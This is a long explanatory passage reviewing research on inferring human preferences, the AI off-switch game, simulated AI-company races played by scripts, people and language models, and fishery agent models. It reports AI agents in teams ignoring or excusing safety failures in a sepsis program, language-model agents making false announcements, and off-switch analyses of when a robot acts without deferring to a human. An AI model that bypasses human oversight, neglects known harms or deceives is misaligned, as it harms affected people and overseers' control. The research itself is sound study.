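People don't value cafés this way, and a sensible algorithm would prefer smaller numbers. If we knew that only one step in the environment carried a reward, the discount factor wouldn't affect which policies are best. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may remove such cases, but the true reward function must then be among those that remain. Their theorem is about the worst case. It rules out a guarantee based only on a nearly correct discount factor, but it doesn't establish how large the error will usually be.

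The same thing happens with errors about where actions lead. Suppose someone walks on a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If each function gives the negative of these rewards for the matching moves to the left, the person behaves identically under both. On a dry floor, where steps always go straight, an AI with the first reward function walks right and one with the second walks left.

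### Learning the errors along with the wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why an algorithm can't use behaviour alone to learn how a person errs, instead of assuming it. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce that behaviour.

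Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Here are four explanations of the house seller:

- The seller wants money and accepts the first offer of at least $15,000.
- The seller wants nothing and sells for $16,000 by reflex.
- The seller wants, at each moment, to do precisely what they then do, and succeeds every time.
- The seller wants to avoid doing precisely that, and fails every time.

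Only the first account is useful to an AI that is meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the other three are the simplest accounts of a whole human life. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two of code, whereas a sensible account has to describe human wants and human biases separately. A sensible account also has an opposite that is almost as simple and produces the same behaviour. In the opposite account, all the rewards are reversed, and the planner reverses them back before using them. An AI that chose this account would work against everything the person wanted.

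The simplicity argument is partly informal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, and they admit that somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The one-line theorem doesn't have this weakness, but it applies only to an algorithm given nothing except behaviour. People interpreting each other know more, or at least assume more. They assume that a person who trips on the stairs did not want to fall, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and conclude that programmers have to supply them, since watching the person for longer can't replace them.

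### Simulated people with known biases

The harm that the wrong model does in practice is hard to test on real people, because nobody knows their true rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore used simulated people. They generated 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. Leaving any of three situations earned a reward, and each of the three rewards could take four values, which made 64 possible reward functions. An AI watched a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its probability for each reward function.

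One of the nine kinds of person was perfectly rational. The other eight chose by softmax or had a bias, such as overestimating their control over chance events, expecting good luck, or looking only a few steps ahead. When the AI assumed that a biased person was a softmax maximizer, watching that person could make its conclusions worse. The probability it gave the true reward function could fall below the 1 in 64 it started with.

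For example, a person on a grid who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because the large reward is too far away to enter the plan. An AI that assumes softmax concludes that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

In many cases, the AI did much better than with softmax even if it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it mistook a person with a fixed planning horizon for one who discounts the future too steeply, or the reverse. In these simulations, a rough model of the person's decision procedure was often more useful than the assumption that they were roughly rational.

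Chan and colleagues also found that an AI with the correct model often learns more from biased people than from rational ones. In their simulation, a driver had to merge into another lane, and the AI had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. The AI was told how far ahead the driver planned. The last column converts the paper's scores into the probability the AI typically assigned to the true weight, starting from 25%.

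| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Probability of the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.562 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.004 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight on speed, so the AI learned almost nothing about that weight. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the AI could infer the weight from their driving.

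Noise can be informative for the same reason. If one action is worth θ and the other is worth nothing, a maximizer always takes the first, whether θ is 1 or 3. A softmax agent at temperature 1 takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1 and 95% when θ is 3, so the frequency of its mistakes reveals how much it cares. Noise and bias need not prevent an AI from learning what someone wants, provided it knows which of them it is looking at. These were tiny worlds, though, and each simulated person had just one bias, while real people have many at once.

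### Do small errors in the model stay small?

Mistaking a short-sighted person for a noisy one is a large error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether smaller errors do proportionally less damage. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, the average of $\log(\pi^*/\tilde\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the probability that the person takes an action and $\tilde\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to it.

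Their first theorem shows that if actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any set of observations and any model, there is a person who differs from the model by as little as we like but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones. This person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, so we would be extremely unlikely to meet such a person.

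Their other theorem gives a guarantee under an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, when the reward for something goes up, the person must not start to like it less. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,E[D]$$

where $c$ is a constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model halves the most that the inferred rewards can be off by, in squared distance.

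Hong and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds with lava, a goal of unknown value, and a stopping place worth 1. In these worlds, 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, and the simulated people either underestimated how often that happened or cared too little about the future. The researchers also used a game in which the AI infers the location of a landing pad while a simulated player, who misjudges the engines or is still learning to fly, lands a spacecraft. In every case, small errors in the model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward.

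Ten real people then played the landing game, and they tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them and treated it as the true human. As they changed the AI's model step by step from a nearly perfect pilot into that program, the inferred landing site became more accurate. This is encouraging, but each step was designed to bring the model closer to a known truth. A researcher who doesn't know how people decide could spend years refining the noise term instead.

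Skalse and Abate object that squared distance is a poor measure of error. Suppose one person values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0, and another values coffee at 0.01 and tea at 0. The two reward functions are almost identical by that measure but rank the drinks in opposite orders. At temperature 1, the first person chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second chooses it 49.75% of the time, so slightly misreading these frequencies is enough to mistake one person for the other. Skalse and Abate also point out that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity normally holds.

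The two pairs of results conflict less than they seem to. Each experiment had only one unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the inferred reward could not hide a large error by balancing a charge against a payment, as the café's reward function does. The bound in the guarantee is also proportional to the error in the model, so the guarantee is weak when the model has the wrong procedure. If a softmax model gives the house seller a 1% chance of accepting $16,000, and the seller accepts it every week, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, compared with about 0.1 for a model that gives acceptance a 90% chance.

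### Asking a human for permission

An AI that is unsure what someone wants can also ask. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors studied this in the off-switch game, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, do nothing, which is worth 0, or defer to the human, who then either approves the action or switches the robot off. The robot cares only about what the human gets. If the human approves an action worth $U$ with probability $p(U)$, then deferring gains

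$$E[p(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

compared with the better of acting and doing nothing.

Suppose $U$ is either +1 or −1. A softmax human at temperature 1 approves a good action 73% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time. The next table compares this human with four others, when the robot thinks the action is 50% likely to be good and when it thinks the action is 90% likely to be good.

| The human | Gain from deferring, 50% sure | Gain from deferring, 90% sure |
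|---|---|---|
| Always judges correctly | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | +0.23 | −0.17 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | −0.80 |
| Misled by appearances | −0.50 | −0.90 |

The human in the last row approves exactly the bad actions, perhaps because they come with the most convincing explanations.

At even odds, a robot gains by deferring to a softmax human at every temperature. Whenever $E[U]$ is zero, the gain equals the covariance between approval and $U$, which is positive for anyone more likely to approve better actions. A modeller who varied only the temperature would conclude that a robot with no idea whether its plan is good should always ask. That conclusion is wrong for the human who approves everything, since even a tiny penalty for asking would make deferring a mistake. It is worse for the human misled by appearances, because a robot that took this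 person for a softmax human would expect to gain 0.23 by deferring but would lose 0.50.

When the robot is 90% sure, noise alone is enough to change the answer. Acting at once is worth 0.80 on average, and deferring to the softmax human is worth only 0.63. To see where the change happens, let $q$ be the robot's confidence that the action is good, with $q$ at least one half, and let $r$ be the probability that the human judges correctly, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth $qr-(1-q)(1-r)$, which equals $q+r-1$, while acting is worth $2q-1$. The gain from deferring is therefore

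$$r - q$$

so the robot should defer only if the human is more reliable than the robot is confident. At 90% confidence, a softmax human would need a temperature below about 0.46.

If the robot is certain of $U$, it can't gain anything by deferring to any kind of human, because $p(U)\,U$ is never more than the larger of $U$ and 0. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for two kinds of imperfect human. One compares utilities with normally distributed errors, and the other makes no random errors but can't tell apart options whose utilities are too close. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's utilities from 30 noisy comparisons. The robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate, but it sometimes did with methods that kept track of its uncertainty. The robot knew the form and amount of the human's noise, so the simulations did not test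 what happens when it is wrong about them.

An AI could easily misjudge how noisy a person's choices are. Companies train language models on comparisons in which people must say which of two answers is better, even if they find neither better and don't consider them equal. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon point out that such people may answer one way today and the other way tomorrow, and then look irrational to the AI. In the off-switch game, this could make the robot less willing to defer to the human. Suppose a human always recognises a harmful action, but earlier forced choices have led the robot to treat them as a softmax human at temperature 1. If the robot is 90% sure of its plan, it expects to lose 0.17 by deferring and goes ahead, although deferring would have gained 0.10.

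## What changes when scripted agents in AI-risk simulations are replaced by people or language models?

The off-switch game represented humans with formulas. Simulations of AI risk often represent companies and governments in a similar way, with agents that follow a script the modeller wrote. Two papers from 2026 describe what happened when researchers put people, and then language models, into a simulated race between AI companies. Comparing the results shows which of the simulation's conclusions depended on the scripts.

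### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, study two companies that are developing the same technology. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe takes a company one step forward and Unsafe takes it one and a half. Each round also pays a small amount:

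| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead then wins 100, or each gets 50 if they are level. But a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings, prize included. The probability of this is

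$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{Unsafe rounds}}{\text{all rounds}}$$

where $p_{\max}$, the maximum risk, is 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90. Companies that tie face the same risk. A company that finishes behind doesn't, however recklessly it played.

If both companies always play Safe, each earns 59 on average. If both always play Unsafe, each earns $68(1-p_{\max})$, which is 61.2 at a maximum risk of 0.10, 27.2 at 0.60 and 6.8 at 0.90.

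### What the scripted players do

In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, each of 100 players follows one of four scripts. Always Safe and Always Unsafe play the same move every round. The other two scripts copy the rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Players tend to copy the scripts of those who earn more, and occasionally switch scripts at random, which the model treats as mutation noise.

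Always Safe does badly at every risk level. In a nine-round race against it, a player who starts Unsafe and then copies gets half a step ahead and stays there. One Unsafe round in nine carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum risk is 0.90, so this player earns about 99 on average. Starting Safe and then copying does well when the maximum risk is 0.90. Against Always Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it never faces the setback. It earns 16.6, while a second Always Unsafe player would earn 6.8.

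The most common script is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 0.10, starting Unsafe and then copying the other player at 0.60, and starting Safe and then copying at 0.90. The share of Unsafe choices hardly changes between 0.10 and 0.60, because two copiers who both start Unsafe never stop, but it falls from 98% at 0.60 to 2% at 0.90. A regulator who trusted this model would expect raising the maximum risk from 0.60 to 0.90, perhaps through stricter liability, to end nearly all unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han report that the model's results are stable over a wide range of mutation rates, as long as players reliably imitate higher earners.

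### People in the same race

They then had people play the race online in pairs for money, and 340 finished. They had preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 0.90 than at 0.60, but found no difference. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 0.60 and 56.4% at 0.90.

After seeing this, Fernández Domingos and Han added a group with a maximum risk of 0.10, who chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because these people took part later and 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 0.60 group. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the risk level has no significant effect.

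People responded more to what happened during the race. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. For example, someone who chose Unsafe 45% of the time after the rival played Safe would choose it about 65% of the time after the rival played Unsafe, whereas a scripted agent that copies its rival's last move would go from 0% to 100%. People who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later, though the evidence is borderline once the regression includes the other factors.

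The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. In the full regression, being ahead clearly makes people less likely to choose Unsafe only if both players have just played Safe. If the player has just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect has the opposite sign. The researchers ran these exploratory analyses after their planned tests had found nothing.

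Fernández Domingos and Han fit the scripted model to the human results best by adding noise. They raise the mutation rate to 5% and make players much less reliable at copying success. A player who compares scripts with someone earning 50 more switches 62% of the time at the fitted setting, compared with practically always at the original one. This brings the predicted averages closer to the human ones, but it is weak evidence that people follow the scripts. If noise made all four scripts equally common, players would choose Unsafe exactly half the time at every risk level, because swapping Safe and Unsafe turns the four scripts into each other. The human averages, 56% to 64%, are not far from that.

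In the race, the collapse between 0.60 and 0.90 persists under moderate noise, but enough noise removes it too. The race is therefore not a clean example of a conclusion that survives noise but fails under another procedure.

The kind of noise also matters. Mutation changes which script a player adopts, but a player could also make mistakes while following a script. If two players start with Safe and then copy each other's previous move, they also copy each other's mistakes back and forth. When each makes a mistake on 5% of moves, they choose Unsafe on an average of 19% of moves in a nine-round race.

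### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had each of seven language models play the race against copies of itself. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for the scripts, for people (excluding the first round) and for the five models whose results the paper lists by risk level.

| Maximum risk | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
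| Scripts | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of these models reproduces the collapse between 0.60 and 0.90. Like the scripts, the three Gemini models choose Unsafe less often as the risk rises, but the two OpenAI models show no such trend. Each figure for a language model comes from only ten races, and Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

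Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, chose Unsafe on nearly every move at a risk of 0.10 and on almost none at 0.90. Its overall average was 33%, so it must have almost always chosen Safe at 0.60 too. Its use of Unsafe drops sharply, as the scripts' does, but at a lower risk. Its choices also give two identical players the highest payoff, because 0.10 is the only one of these risks at which playing Unsafe together beats the 59 from playing Safe together. Races between copies can't show whether Opus 5 worked this out or follows a simple rule such as accepting small risks.

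Language models had behaved differently from scripted agents before. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Mistral Large played AI users, developers and regulators. The scripted version usually ended with users trusting AI while developers broke the rules and regulators let them. When users couldn't see the regulator's reputation, those played by GPT-4o usually distrusted AI, and GPT-4o regulators enforced the rules more often. Buscemi and colleagues considered the comparison fair partly because both kinds of agent are random. Language models are random because they pick words with a softmax function, but that function compares words rather than payoffs.

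### The same average from different procedures

In the first five rounds, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, and people chose it 56% of the time. To test whether they also made decisions the same way, Pham and colleagues trained a classifier for each group to predict the next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Both classifiers were only slightly better than guessing, so these shares are weak evidence on their own. For people, though, the regression independently confirms that the rival's last move matters.

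Companies that play Unsafe equally often on average can respond differently to a change, like the four groups of drivers who all parked illegally on 20% of trips. Suppose one company chooses at random, playing Unsafe 56% of the time, and another copies a rival that plays Unsafe 56% of the time. If their rivals commit to Safe, the first company carries on as before, while the second stops playing Unsafe a round later. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour, for example through monitoring and credible commitments. That is good advice for companies that copy their rivals, but it would not change the behaviour of companies that choose at random.

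People also played in more varied ways than GPT-5-nano. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Giving each copy of a model a different personality might add variety, but it can also make attitude to risk affect play much more than it does among people. Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the models' Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

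There is also no standard correction for converting a language model's choices into human ones. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare the two in strategic games, and the differences vary from study to study. For instance, GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people do, while in a guessing game language models came closer to the Nash equilibrium than people did.

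### The same game in different words

A noisy maximizer's choices don't depend on how a game is worded. Pham and colleagues tested whether a language model's choices do by adding a card to the prompt that showed how each pair of moves would affect the player's payoff, progress and risk in the current round. All of this followed from rules already in the prompt, but Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true effect may be small. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, and most of the difference built up later in the races.

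Telling the game as various stories and replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q produced larger differences. When P meant Safe, six stories changed the choices by up to 34 percentage points compared with a version without a story, but none did when Q meant Safe.

The story test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that couldn't follow the game. In a separate comprehension test, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A model that loses track of the race may be unusually easy to sway with words. The comprehension test covered only this model, so we don't know whether the seven models in the main comparison kept track any better.

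Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that newer models can also ignore the stakes of a game about a shared danger. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, they lose whatever they have left with probability $p$. The group does best by paying nothing if $p$ is below one half, and exactly 120 in total if it is above.

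Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share, 2 per round, at every positive risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. At a risk of 0.1, paying an equal share leaves each player with 20, while paying nothing would leave them with 36 on average. At zero risk, a softmax player would pay 0 more often than 2 at any temperature, so softmax errors would not produce a steady payment of 2.

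Several models correctly identified which strategy earned more at a given risk but kept paying about the same amount. This was partly due to the prompt's wording. The original prompt said the group "must" reach the target, and most models paid less at zero risk when the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered. Huynh and colleagues also point out that when six copies of one model play together, an agent that responds to the stakes can look just like one that follows a fixed rule.

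### Scripts and language models in one world

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, ran scripted agents and language models in the same simulated world. Twenty agents build up ordinary industry, green industry and armies, and can attack their neighbours to steal industry. Ordinary industry and armies use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The language models' prompts included the false claim that green industry could restore the biosphere.

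Ten fixed numbers determine what a scripted agent does, seven for what it builds and three for how it attacks. The other agents all ran on gpt-5-mini, which read a description of the situation and then decided what to do. Bhandary and colleagues gave both kinds the same rules, starting resources and biosphere, but they could not match the behavioural settings, because gpt-5-mini has no setting for, say, a 30% chance of attacking a chosen target. So they drew the scripts' numbers at random and afterwards selected the 1% of scripted runs closest to each language-model experiment in resources and attack rate.

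These scripts reproduced the overall course of the language-model runs but not the effects of changing the prompt, some of which were large. When agents could announce their next attack, the share of runs that ended in extinction fell from 40% to 7%, but the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. The scripts can't reproduce these effects because they don't read announcements. They also can't show what happens when agents can't see their neighbours' resources, because the scripts' attack rule always uses that information. The researchers selected the closest runs after the fact, which makes even the match in overall course less impressive.

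Noise might explain one of the paper's main findings, that the language models' announcements were false 44% of the time even when the prompt didn't permit lying. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch between an announcement and the next action as a lie, so an agent that sincerely announced a target, and then picked again at random among five neighbours, would be counted as lying 80% of the time. To tell deceit from inconsistency, we would need to know what the agent intended when it made the announcement.

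### Teams in which nobody checks

The agents in these simulations mostly compete. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) instead studies agents that share a goal, and compares a team's work with a single agent's. The team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

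Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders kept to their own part of the program and often didn't test the whole. When they noticed that the program was missing sick patients, they were more likely than a lone agent to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to someone else.

Independent errors can't produce this pattern, because they would make a team more likely than a lone agent to discover a problem. On the sepsis task, some member of the team discovered the harm in 27% of runs, averaged over the models. If a lone agent also discovered it in only 27% of runs, nine copies with independent errors would discover it in $1-0.73^9$, or 94%, of runs. With Mythos Preview, the lone agent discovered it more often than the team did. Correlated errors can't produce the pattern either,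 because even if all nine agents always erred together, the team would still do as well as one agent. Errors could explain the result only if being in a team made each member err much more often, and that increase would itself need explaining.

A single decision procedure could produce both the careful lone agent and the careless team, though. An agent that does its assigned job will test the whole program if that is its job, and only one part if the manager assigns it one part. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible. A maximizer that cared about the safety goal would want someone to test the whole program whether it worked alone or in a team.

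The two explanations imply different remedies. If lapses were independent, extra reviewers should help, but in the experiment, having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's code, worked better. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, and by 32 when the manager also wrote a safety specification.

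The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Testing, discovering and fixing statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but only observed these behaviours, so something else could have caused both the behaviours and the outcomes. The language model that labelled the behaviours in the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels. All five models were Anthropic's, and even among these, Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on the news task.

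## How can a modeller test whether a finding depends on the decision procedure?

Putting people and language models into the race between AI companies showed that some of its results depended on the scripts. A modeller can look for such dependence without running an experiment on anyone, by giving the simulated agents other ways of deciding. A sensible order of work is:

1. Write the conclusion as a statement that a run of the model could contradict.
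2. Name the mechanism behind it.
3. Vary the amount of noise.
4. Vary the form of the noise.
5. Replace the decision procedure and keep everything else the same.
6. Report the conditions under which the conclusion fails.

### Closing a fishing ground

For example, a regulator might be deciding whether to close the best of three fishing grounds. A trip there brings in 10 tonnes of fish, a trip to the second-best ground 9, and a trip to the poorest 5. A modeller simulates boats that maximize their catch and concludes that the closure would reduce catches only slightly.

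The claim that the closure reduces the catch "little" is too vague to fail a test. A testable version specifies a quantity, an intervention, a limit and a period, such as "in the year after the closure, the average catch per trip falls by at most 15%". The mechanism is that boats switch to the second-best ground, so the modeller can look for exceptions among procedures that give a boat no reason to switch there.

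A maximizer's catch falls from 10 to 9, or by 10%. With epsilon-greedy errors it falls from $10-2\varepsilon$ to $9-2\varepsilon$, so the loss is

$$\frac{1}{10-2\varepsilon}$$

which rises from 10% with no errors to 12.5% with pure chance. With softmax errors the loss stays between 8.0% and 12.5% at every temperature. The conclusion survives any amount of either.

Neither formula allows for skippers who misjudge one particular ground. Suppose that on 30% of trips they think the poorest ground will yield 9.5 tonnes, and that on the rest they underrate it just enough for the errors to average zero. Before the closure, these errors make no difference because the best ground still looks better. After the closure, the boats make 30% of their trips to the poorest ground. Their average catch falls by 22%, to 7.8 tonnes, so changing the form of the noise overturns the conclusion.

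The other procedures are satisficing, learning and habit. Satisficing boats look at the grounds in random order and accept the first that yields at least 8 tonnes. Learning boats pick a ground at random on 30% of trips and otherwise go where their past trips brought in the most. Habitual boats choose among the open grounds in proportion to the strength of each habit. At the start, they make 80% of their trips to the best ground and 10% to each of the others.

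| Boats | Catch before | Catch after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 10.6% |
| Learning | 9.4 | 8.4 | 10.6% |
| Satisficing | 9.5 | 9 | 5.3% |
| Habitual | 9.4 | 7 | 25.5% |

The learning boats do as well as the epsilon-greedy ones because they have already learned from their experiments what the other grounds are worth. The habitual boats have visited both remaining grounds equally rarely, so they are as likely to go to the poorest as to the better one. If habits grow with repetition alone, more practice doesn't help, because each boat gradually settles on one ground and about half settle on the poorest.

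The modeller can now report that the closure costs at most 15% if boats maximize with epsilon-greedy or softmax errors, satisfice with this standard, or learn while experimenting. The closure can cost more if they misjudge a particular ground or go by habit. This is more useful to the regulator than calling the finding "robust", because somebody can find out how the skippers choose.

### Choosing the alternatives

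Modellers usually assume that a maximizer uses the values of its options, compares all the options, and knows their values in advance. A minimal set of alternatives drops each assumption in turn. It includes a procedure that ignores values (such as a habit or a fixed rule), one that stops at the first option that is good enough, and one that learns the values from experience. The modeller should add any other procedure if there is evidence that the real system uses it.

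*Agent decision-making* (Wijermans, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) lists questions for finding a decision model that fits its context. Do people make this decision deliberately or without thinking? Do they look back at experience or ahead to expected results? Do they care about other people's outcomes, and do social norms affect them? Can they correct a bad choice later? Skippers choose again before every trip and can correct mistakes, so learning and habit are obvious candidates. The questions narrow the choice of model, but two modellers who give the same answers could still build different agents.

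The guide draws partly on 117 survey responses from people who build social simulations. More than 70% of respondents said their agents pursue goals, remember past experience and respond to other agents. At most 21% included emotions, culture or the ability to work out new rules. A modeller who takes alternatives only from existing models will therefore get a fairly narrow set. Wijermans and colleagues would like comparisons between competing decision models to become a norm in the field.

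Even plentiful evidence about behaviour can be ambiguous. Carrella, Saul and colleagues analysed the logbooks of US West Coast trawlers in *Simple Adaptive Rules Describe Fishing Behaviour Better than Perfect Rationality*. Using only an area's distance from port and how often a boat had fished there in the past year, they correctly predicted 72% of the time which of 32 areas the boat would visit next. That looks like habit, but the skippers, like the animals that kept pressing the lever, might still have been choosing by value.

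### Matching

Before the closure, the habitual boats in the table caught as much as the epsilon-greedy boats and visited each ground as often. The two fleets differed only in their procedure, so the procedure must explain why one lost more than twice as much as the other. Making agents alike in this way before the intervention is called matching.

A modeller who compares agents of unequal skill can mistake a difference in skill for a difference in procedure. Suppose habitual boats visit all three grounds equally often, and their catch falls from 8 to 7 tonnes per trip, or by 12.5%. Perfect maximizers lose 10%, so a modeller who compared the two might attribute the gap to habit. But maximizers so noisy that they choose at random also go from 8 to 7. All three fleets lose one tonne per trip, which is a larger share of the catch for boats that were worse at choosing grounds to begin with.

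Matching the average catch may not be enough. Habitual boats that make 40% of their trips to the best ground and 60% to the second-best also catch 9.4 tonnes. When the best ground closes, their catch falls to 9 tonnes, a drop of only 4.3%, compared with 25.5% for the habitual boats in the table. Where possible, a modeller should match the agents' choices as well as their performance.

Matching can also make the comparison less realistic. If habit makes boats worse at finding fish, a real habitual fleet catches less than a maximizing one, and the matched fleet may not resemble any real fleet. Matching also leaves out how the boats acquired their skill. Habitual boats can favour the best ground only if something other than habit once led them there, and that might help them again after the closure. A regulator would want to see both the matched comparison, which isolates the effect of the procedure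 at a given level of skill, and an unmatched one, which includes the procedure's effect on skill.

### Thirteen ways to run a fishing fleet

Carrella and colleagues simulated the fishery's 90 trawlers with 13 decision rules, running each rule 1,006 times. They first worked out how easily boats catch each species and how much a boat can hold, using simulated boats that fished where the real fleet had fished from 2011 to 2014. They kept these settings the same for every rule, so that no rule could gain an advantage from settings that suited it better. Then they tuned most of the rules to data from the same years and tested all of them on data from 2015 and 2016.

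The error score adds up the gaps, in standard deviations, between the simulated and the real fleet in profits, hours at sea and the share of each fishing quota used. The table gives the scores for seven of the rules. The last column gives the score without the error for one rare species, the yelloweye rockfish.

| Rule | Error | Error without yelloweye |
|---|---|---|
| Explore nearby, return, or copy a boat that earns more | 10.4 | 7 |
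| Fish where the real fleet used to fish | 14.4 | 11 |
| Epsilon-greedy learner | 28.4 | 16 |
| Perfect knowledge, softmax choice between areas | 44.6 | 10 |
| Satisficer | 45.5 | 42 |
| Perfect knowledge, best spot every time | 52.3 | 11 |
| Random | 57.2 | 54 |

The best adaptive rule clearly beats both perfect and random boats. It also does well without tuning, with an error of 11.8. *Comparing cognitive models in dynamic agent-based models* (Madsen, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) presents this kind of comparison as a general way to choose between decision models. Its adaptive agents matched statistical models on the data used for tuning but outperformed them on the data held back.

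Most of the error for the perfect boats, which know where every fish is, comes from the yelloweye. The whole fleet is allowed to land only 0.6 tonnes of it a year, and real boats land about 7% of that. The perfect boats target it and, judging by their error scores, land roughly 77% of the quota with softmax choice and 89% without. On everything else, the softmax boats come much closer to the best adaptive rule. The yelloweye error matters because the low quota exists to protect a depleted species, and a regulator who trusted the perfect boats would expect the fleet to target it.

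Simple rules do not always beat maximizers either. The satisficer, which stays put unless it earns less than a set share of the fleet's average, scored slightly worse than the softmax maximizer. Its tuned version was too easily satisfied, and its catches declined year after year. Carrella and colleagues found other settings that fit well, but these turned the boats into fierce competitors that no longer satisficed in any ordinary sense. Tuning a procedure to fit the data can therefore turn it into a different procedure.

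The study doesn't separate the effect of the decision procedure from the effect of knowledge. All the adaptive boats except the satisficer are modelled as seeking profit, as the perfect boats are, and Carrella and colleagues describe the difference as one of ability rather than objectives. The perfect boats might do badly because they maximize or because they know too much. A maximizer that had to learn where the fish were would help to distinguish these explanations. The epsilon-greedy learner comes closest to one, and its results fall in between.

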